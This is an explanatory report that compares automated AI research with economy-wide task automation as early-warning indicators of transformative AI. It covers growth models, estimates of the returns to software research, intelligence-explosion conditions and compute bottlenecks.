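# Early-warning indicators for transformative AI: automated AI research or automation across the economy

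## What an early-warning indicator is and what the two candidates measure

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when it will come, and AI companies, governments and workers would all need to prepare if they knew it was close. An early-warning indicator is a measurement that changes far enough ahead of an impact for people to act.

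Two candidates dominate the debate over what to measure. The first is AI research automation, in which AI does some or all of the work of AI research and development (R&D). People watch it because AI that improves AI could make progress self-reinforcing. The second is economy-wide task automation, in which AI does the tasks of paid work across occupations and industries. People watch it because these tasks produce most economic output. The case for each indicator rests on a model of economic growth.

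Much of the evidence about both indicators comes from capability evaluations. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum technical report on the practice of large AI developers, describes an evaluation as a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. The test may be a set of exam questions that software can mark quickly, or a trial that compares how novices with and without a model's help perform a complicated procedure. Measuring how widely people use AI requires other sources, such as surveys and payroll records.

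A trigger is a preset level of an indicator at which a developer or government must act. In the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers name a dangerous capability in advance, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. If a model has that capability, some frameworks require particular safeguards, and others require developers to assess the risk further. Some laws also set thresholds.

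Suppose a test measures whether AI can reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers. The test is an evaluation. The best score any model has reached, tracked across releases, is an indicator. A rule that a developer must tighten its security once that score passes 80% is a trigger.

### An experiment and an insurance claim

A researcher at an AI company might suspect that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. To test this, she writes the code, trains two small models that differ only in data order, watches both runs for crashes, compares the results and decides whether a larger test is worth the money. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into roughly these steps: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI could take over part of this work, such as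 suggesting hypotheses, or a team of AI agents could do all of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Economy-wide automation would include the work of an insurance claims handler. When a driver reports a dented door, the handler reads the policy, looks at the photographs and the repair estimate, phones the garage, checks for signs of fraud, decides what to pay and writes to the customer. This work doesn't improve AI, but an economy consists largely of work like it, and AI research employs very few people by comparison.

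The two candidates overlap most in programming, which is ordinary paid work in thousands of firms and also a large part of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that existing tests of AI research ability mostly cover software engineering, so a jump in those scores is evidence of progress on both candidates and does little to distinguish them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish more clearly between narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. They concede that this clean division is "a strong simplification". AI may well improve fastest wherever a computer can check the answer, which includes algorithm design but also much of mathematics and most coding.

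### From capability to use to effect

For any task, we can ask whether AI can do it, whether AI is doing it, and whether output or progress changed as a result. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. A model might settle old insurance claims correctly in a test while the insurer keeps its human handlers because its software is twenty years old or its lawyers have concerns. If the insurer does hand the claims over, customers may still get their cars back no sooner, because the repairs are the slow part. Similarly, a research model might design sound experiments that nobody lets it run, or run many experiments that are delayed because they all need the same chips.

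Cunningham and colleagues explicitly distinguish capability from use. They call R&D automatable when AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.

Both candidates have measures at all three links:

| Link | AI research automation | Economy-wide task automation |
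|---|---|---|
| Capability: can AI do it? | Scores on tests such as replicating machine-learning papers or picking which research idea will work | Share of freelance projects that AI completes to a standard a client would accept |
| Use: is AI doing it? | How researchers spend their hours; which research decisions they leave to AI | Share of firms, workers or tasks that rely on AI |
| Effect: did anything change? | How fast AI algorithms improve | Output per worker, employment, economic growth |

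A fair comparison looks at both candidates at the same link, benchmark against benchmark or effect against effect. It is easy to mix links without noticing, for example by setting a research benchmark beside national growth figures. The benchmark will have moved years earlier, but most of that gap could come from comparing a capability with an effect, so the gap alone doesn't show that research automation gives the earlier warning.

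The gaps between links are wide at present. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, later passed on 15.8%. The pass rate rose sixfold, but the model still failed on more than four projects in five. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead its index of general capability. This is a small sample from one employer, but it suggests that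 a model can score highly on tests without producing usable work.

Effects lag even further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Models were much weaker for a long part of that period, and an executive could easily miss a small gain. Even so, anyone who relied on this measure would have missed a great deal of progress in capability.

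### Four quantities

Single benchmarks make poor long-run indicators because the best models soon score near the maximum, and the test can then no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Different models have taken different tests, but the sets overlap, so Epoch AI can estimate statistically which tests are harder. A model gets a higher ECI if it does better on the harder tests.

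The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between models or changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful. The first models trained to reason at length before answering came out in September 2024. Since then, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

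The ECI shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for that model, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Hiding these differences is a drawback when choosing between the two candidates, because the ECI combines abilities that bear on AI research with abilities that may not.

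Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in AI methods, apart from growth in hardware. It is the inverse of the amount of computation (compute) needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so if a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, based on the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, at predicting text. They add that a fuller account would also cover what models can do with that skill and whether the gains are the same for small and large models.

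AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute produces the models they release, experimental compute runs research experiments, and inference compute runs finished models for customers or their own staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. If large numbers of AI systems come to work as researchers, they will run on inference compute, but companies have published very little about how much inference compute goes into research.

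The last quantity, elasticity, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the elasticity of US output to labour is about 0.6, so 1% more labour means about 0.6% more output. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects. If a 1% gain in AI capability raised use by 0.5%, and 1% more use raised output by 0.2%, the gain in capability would raise output by only about 0.1%. One low elasticity anywhere in the chain would be enough to make the overall effect that small.

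### Two meanings of "transformative"

Some of the disagreement over indicators comes from the word "transformative." In one sense, the most transformative use of AI is the one that adds the most economic value. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which the newsletter Planned Obsolescence quotes, is close to this sense: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Epoch AI's essay also focuses on economic value, arguing that most of it will come from ordinary work. It concludes that the ability to do ordinary work will probably be more important to track than performance on R&D tasks.

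In the other sense, the most transformative use is the one that most quickly changes what AI can do and who holds power. Cunningham and colleagues worry that an acceleration in AI progress could compress several generations of models into a short period and turn a small technical lead into a very large one. Their example is a single company, or the US government, with capabilities vastly superior to everyone else's. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that if AI development within a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up controlling it, with few colleagues in a position to object. Both scenarios could happen without any prior change in economic growth.

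Two people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about which indicator to track. For example, both might expect AI to do nearly all the research at one leading company, doubling the pace of that company's progress. They might also expect AI to add half a percentage point to yearly economic growth, almost all of it through claims handling, bookkeeping and similar work. Someone who cares about value will want to track the bookkeeping, while someone who cares about power will want to know what is happening inside that company. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what matters to them rather than about facts.

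Test designers face the same choice. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise broad benchmarks that pick their domains by share of economic output or from a standard list of occupations. Their own test leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, because they think anyone tracking the best models should look where those models will have the most impact. That suits their purpose, but a labour ministry that wanted to know how much in wages was at stake would have good reason to choose almost the opposite list.

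The dispute is also partly about facts. Epoch AI's essay argues that automating AI research alone would probably not speed up AI progress dramatically, because research needs experiments as well as thought. If that is right, people who care about power also have less reason to watch for automated research.

### Standards for judging an indicator

Under either meaning, the two candidates can be compared by how much lead time they give, how strongly they are linked to the impact, how easy they are to measure, and whether anyone can act on the reading.

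Lead time is the interval between a change in the indicator and the impact. Some readings come very early. For example, developers can measure how well a model predicts scientific text while it is still in training, before most benchmarks are useful. Lead time can also shrink if advances in AI speed up AI research. Each advance would then arrive sooner than the last, and an indicator that once gave two years' notice might give only a few months'.

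Indicators that change early tend to be less closely tied to the impact. Chan and colleagues write that benchmark scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but not how far away it still is. Effects on output or on the pace of progress are close to the impact itself, but by the time they appear there may be little left to warn of. Measures of use fall somewhere in between, which is a good reason to collect more of them.

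Chan and colleagues rate ordinary capability tests as highly feasible, but comparisons of human, AI and mixed teams as only moderately feasible, because they require skilled participants and carefully matched tasks. Tests that are easy to run also stop being informative as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had already saturated all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. Secrecy also makes measurement harder, especially for research automation, because much of the evidence is held inside a few companies, while statistical agencies routinely publish figures on jobs and output.

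Whether anyone can act on an indicator depends on who sees it and what they control. A company that finds AI doing most of its research can delay a release or add safeguards. A government that sees claims handlers losing their jobs can pay for retraining, but no single decision lets it control automation across thousands of firms. It also cannot respond to figures that companies keep private. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for measures such as the share of AI research spending that goes to compute, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

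## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

The case for watching AI research automation rests on the software feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms and those algorithms yield better AI on the same hardware. Such a loop doesn't guarantee runaway progress. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and faster chips improved the design tools, but this never led to runaway progress in chips. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round requires. Economists have a standard equation for comparing the two.

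### The idea equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research turns into technological progress. Applied to AI algorithms, it is

$$\dot{A} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it improves, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\theta$ is a constant.

Both exponents slow progress down. $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. $\beta$ is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points to two gains that AI researchers can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

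Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$g = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If the number of researchers stays the same, $g$ falls as $A$ rises. Growth stays steady only if the research workforce keeps expanding, and how fast it has to expand depends on the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Each doubling of research labour supports $r$ doublings of efficiency, which means two doublings if $r = 2$ and half a doubling if $r = 0.5$.

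Now let AI do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run one automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour is then proportional to efficiency, so $A$ can stand in for $L$:

$$g = \theta' A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This leaves three possible outcomes:

- If $r$ is below 1, each gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate, and progress fizzles.
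- If $r$ is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.
- If $r$ is above 1, each gain raises the growth rate. This is self-sustaining acceleration, which much of the literature calls a software intelligence explosion.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a worked example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

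Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, the next doubling comes sooner still, and in this model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, efficiency on fixed hardware has some physical limit, and $r$ would drop below 1 before efficiency reached it. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

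Even if $r$ is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because full automation would add a great many researchers at once. This one-off jump in $L$ would raise the growth rate, which would then decline.

Replacing $L$ with $A$ also relies on an unstated assumption. A company can run more copies of a model when running it becomes cheaper, but cheaper training gives the company a more capable model instead. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for cheaper training, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable".

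### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI research is automated, because people have been improving software for decades. Eth and Davidson compare how fast efficiency grew in several fields with how fast research effort grew, using figures mostly from earlier work by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
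| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give image recognition the most weight among these because it is closest to modern AI. Its range is 0.8 to 2.4. The much cruder figure for algorithms in general is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

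Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the data omit. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and instructions for the model, might up to double $r$. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, which let researchers run more experiments and optimise models at new scales. To account for fixed hardware, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

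They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all of AI research and no one intervenes, though they say nobody can be confident either way. That seems about as much as the evidence supports, because each of their corrections is a judgement call that changes the estimate by around a factor of two, and the final range includes values above and below 1.

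Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. Chan and colleagues rely on three from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values fall between 1.2 and 1.9, but one of the 90% intervals runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues also explain why such estimates could be too high or too low. Compute and software improved together, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips, but most of them also leave out progress made after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill estimate the number of researchers by counting people named on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

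### The loop before full automation

The condition $r > 1$ applies once AI does all of the research. An early-warning indicator has to be useful before then, while people and AI share the work. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this case.

They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort, or $R$. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. When efficiency rises by 1%, harder ideas lower the growth rate by $\beta$%. But higher efficiency also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds research effort, which pushes the growth rate back up. The second effect is larger if

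$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor, $r$, is the return to research. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. In the fully automated model above, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to $r > 1$.

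Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year. Research staff and chips at the leading companies have also roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

For the third factor, they use the ECI, treating one point as one unit of capability on a logarithmic scale. Across models, the relationship between ECI and training compute gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

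With values of 1 and 6.5, the product exceeds 1 when $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point would have to increase research effort by at least about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all, but in 2026 Anthropic's own engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. On these numbers, the return is not yet high enough for the loop to sustain itself.

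#### How much the verdict depends on algorithmic progress

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year, and other estimates are much higher. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which is about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers every stage of building a model, but they don't recalculate the threshold for either rate. The table below is this report's own calculation, and it changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

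| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The return in each row is the logarithm of the first column divided by the logarithm of 3, and the threshold is 1 divided by the product of 6.5 and that return. At sixfold progress a year, the threshold is almost identical to the observed 9%. At tenfold, the same 9% is above the threshold. On these data, the loop is strong enough to sustain itself only if progress is above about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

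This doesn't mean that acceleration has begun, since research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew as fast as efficiency, the return to research would still be 1 and the threshold would still be 15%.

The 9% estimate is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift. If the actual gain was twofold, the return would be only about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. But the recent return could also be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent return would be about twice as high, above even the 15% threshold.

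#### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli objects that the calculations so far all treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Alec Radford, for example, led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could have done his job. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute gets done on those tasks.

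Acceleration requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. Without efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks as capability improves, and the automated workforce never grows.

Each kind of progress has its own version of $r$, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency version is estimated at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), based on efficiency growing about 2.5 times a year and research staff about 2.4 times a year. The capability version is estimated at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In simulations that draw each input from its plausible range, both exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns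 against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli uses "efficiency" to mean the efficiency of running models, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mean the efficiency of training them, but both calculations come out close to the threshold and depend on how fast algorithms are improving.

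A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of model development than at others, which could produce growth spurts. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. If total cost is the sum of the costs of two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the total.

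### The compute objection

The strongest objection to the software feedback loop is that experiments need chips. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

Let research output $F$ depend on experimental compute $K$ and research labour $L$:

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

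Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, assumed here to be one half. If $K$ and $L$ both equal 1 today, $F$ is also 1. Epoch AI has illustrated the objection with an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes the exponent on each input about $-0.43$. As $L$ grows without limit while $K$ stays at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and $F$ approaches $0.5^{-2.33}$, or about 5, so an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would raise research output only about fivefold.

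A fivefold increase would matter a great deal, but growth would still slow once $F$ reached its ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and nothing would offset this.

Davidson shows in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. The table gives the ceiling for several elasticities, again with a weight of one half on compute.

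| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the condition $r > 1$ still applies. If it is below 1, progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. But in that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

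If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1, there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, but compute still weakens its effect. The feedback loop then accelerates progress only if $r(1-\gamma) > 1$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. With half the weight on compute, $r$ has to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill put the weight at about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1, so the loop would fall short even without a ceiling.

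The same dilution affects the 9% reading from Anthropic. The engineers reported how much more work they got done, but their work is only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour amounts to about 3% more research effort per ECI point, which is well below all three thresholds. This calculation is also new. The compute objection could therefore matter more to the verdict than the dispute over algorithmic progress.

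### Two estimates that contradict each other

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They infer that compute and researchers are easier to substitute the more companies increase compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages.

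The first estimate is 2.58, comfortably above 1. On this reading, compute would not block the loop.

For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so they measure research compute relative to training compute. They estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without adding experiments.

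Whether companies appear to substitute compute for researchers depends on how the price of an experiment is measured. A unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace those experiments.

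Both estimates are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This especially undermines the second estimate, because once the regression holds training compute constant, research compute is constant too, and only headcount is left to vary. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but the two values fall on opposite sides of the critical value of 1, so they imply opposite conclusions about whether there is a ceiling.

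### Can researchers get more out of the same chips?

Davidson's main reply is that researchers need experiments, and each experiment can come to require less computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't.

Efficiency gains let researchers run more of the experiments they need only if they can learn enough from models of a given capability. If they must test ideas near the size of the latest model, the gains don't help, because companies use them to make the latest model more capable. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress did not slow down. This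 is good evidence against the extreme case in which extra labour is useless, though the number of researchers also grew, which may have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the condition for acceleration. Learning from runs a thousandth of the size gives a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of useful experiments. To keep the feedback loop going, automated researchers would have to learn from runs that are ever smaller relative to frontier runs.

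Automated researchers could also get more out of the same chips by catching bugs before an experiment starts, dropping weak ideas earlier, stopping runs as soon as the answer is clear and studying each result more thoroughly. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best, instead of as good as the median. Their median answer was six times. If that is even roughly right, a fivefold ceiling on the speedup from unlimited superhuman researchers looks too low. However, the survey was small, and the respondents were guessing about a situation none of them had seen.

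Davidson also argues that some improvements, such as giving a model better tools, need few large experiments. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times or more and mean that compute limits progress only in the later stages. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he gives a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. His arguments make the manufacturing figure look too pessimistic, but they support a high ceiling better than they support acceleration, because compute's weight in research can keep the effective returns below 1 even when there is no ceiling.

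Fixed hardware could slow the loop during training as well. Large training runs take months, so each generation of automated researchers might have to wait that long for the next. Eth and Davidson think this would delay acceleration rather than prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still make it effectively ten times larger.

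A harder problem to solve is that many past improvements worked best on large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the main training run rose by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If that pattern is inherent to the technology, progress from better algorithms would stop once companies had exhausted the improvements possible at their current scale. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit larger models because they expected a growing supply of chips. If the supply were fixed, they would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

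### What an evaluator would need to measure

The three-factor product can pass 1 while AI progress still looks ordinary, because the condition concerns whether the growth rate is rising, not how high it is. The three factors are therefore attractive early-warning indicators.

The most urgent measurement is the growth of algorithmic efficiency at the leading companies. Published rates of progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, partly because public estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain. An evaluator would need to know how much compute was used to train recent models, and how efficiency varies across several scales, to tell whether new methods work only on the largest models. The evaluator would also need to track the compute required to run a model at a given level of performance, because it determines how many automated researchers a fixed number of chips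 can support.

Evaluators also need to measure growth in research effort. This requires data on how much a company spends on research staff, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and how each has changed. Without this data, evaluators can't tell whether fast algorithmic progress reflects high returns to research or a lot more research.

The response of research effort to AI capability is the hardest quantity to observe. A randomised trial could compare how much whole research teams achieve with an older and a newer model, which would measure it better than asking engineers how much faster they feel. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating it indirectly, as the value of extra capability relative to extra copies of the AI, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to inference. Rough estimates from 2023 imply that one more ECI point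 is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies. Inference would then have to take up at least half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold growth figure shows that this share is rising quickly, but nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to half without knowing its starting level.

Finally, an evaluator would need to know how well research labour can replace experimental compute. Companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of each, using AI researchers in place of people to reduce the cost, and record the smallest experiment that still predicts results at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues propose a much cheaper first step, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Compute is not yet the constraint if doubling the researchers alone would achieve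 almost as much as doubling both. If it would achieve almost nothing, progress would be limited mainly by compute, even with a million automated researchers.

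## The case that automating ordinary work matters more

The software feedback loop involves a small number of researchers and the chips they use. In Epoch AI's 2025 essay on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work across the economy, even once it can do research.

Erdil and Barnett are arguing against the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which Erdil and Barnett count as research, in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hopes AI could cure all diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else".

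The case against this view has three premises:

- Research explains only a small part of past economic growth.
- Replacing labour with machines can drive growth by itself.
- A researcher's job requires such a wide range of skills that AI will be able to do most other jobs first.

"Research" here means all R&D, from drugs to semiconductors, and AI research is a small part of it. Erdil and Barnett concede that an AI that automated all of this research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but they think other uses of such an AI would be more valuable.

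Erdil also has a commercial interest in the answer. He later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, according to the description of the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In that episode, he doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible but expected the economy to eventually double every year or two.

### How much growth comes from research

Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett credit research with about 0.4 percentage points of that. Privately funded research accounts for half of this contribution, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other half comes from public research, which makes up only a quarter of research spending but has wider benefits. Capital contributed far more, about half of productivity growth, as firms gave their workers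 more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods.

The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research, roughly in proportion to their contributions to productivity growth (50% and 10%). It spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The elasticity of output to labour is 0.6, around five times the estimate for research. If AI can replace labour, it would be most valuable to replace the kind the economy spends most on.

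The usual reply is that these figures undercount spillovers. A firm that invents a better way to route delivery vans earns only part of the value, because its rivals copy the method. The statistics may then record the copying as better management. Firms also spend too little on research if they can't keep most of the benefit, so low spending doesn't prove that research has low value.

Erdil and Barnett answer that productivity differs between countries and periods for many reasons that have little to do with research. They also test the assumption most favourable to their opponents, that research is the source of all growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues take this view in a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Even under this assumption, the elasticity of output to research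 spending is about 0.3, half that of labour.

This argument is good on where value lies today but weaker on what drives growth. Firms could buy barcode scanners only because someone had invented them, yet growth accounting credits much of the benefit to capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that capital normally can't sustain growth without new technology that makes labour more productive, and that the capital stock tends to grow in line with output.

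By a rough calculation, if labour earns 60% of income, each point of TFP growth produces about 1.7 points of labour productivity growth once investment has caught up. The 0.4 points from research then become about 0.7, or more than a third of the total. If research accounts for all 0.8 points of TFP growth, its contribution rises to about 1.3 points, or 70%. So the claim that research explains little growth depends heavily on how much TFP growth comes from management, diffusion and learning on the job, which nobody has measured well.

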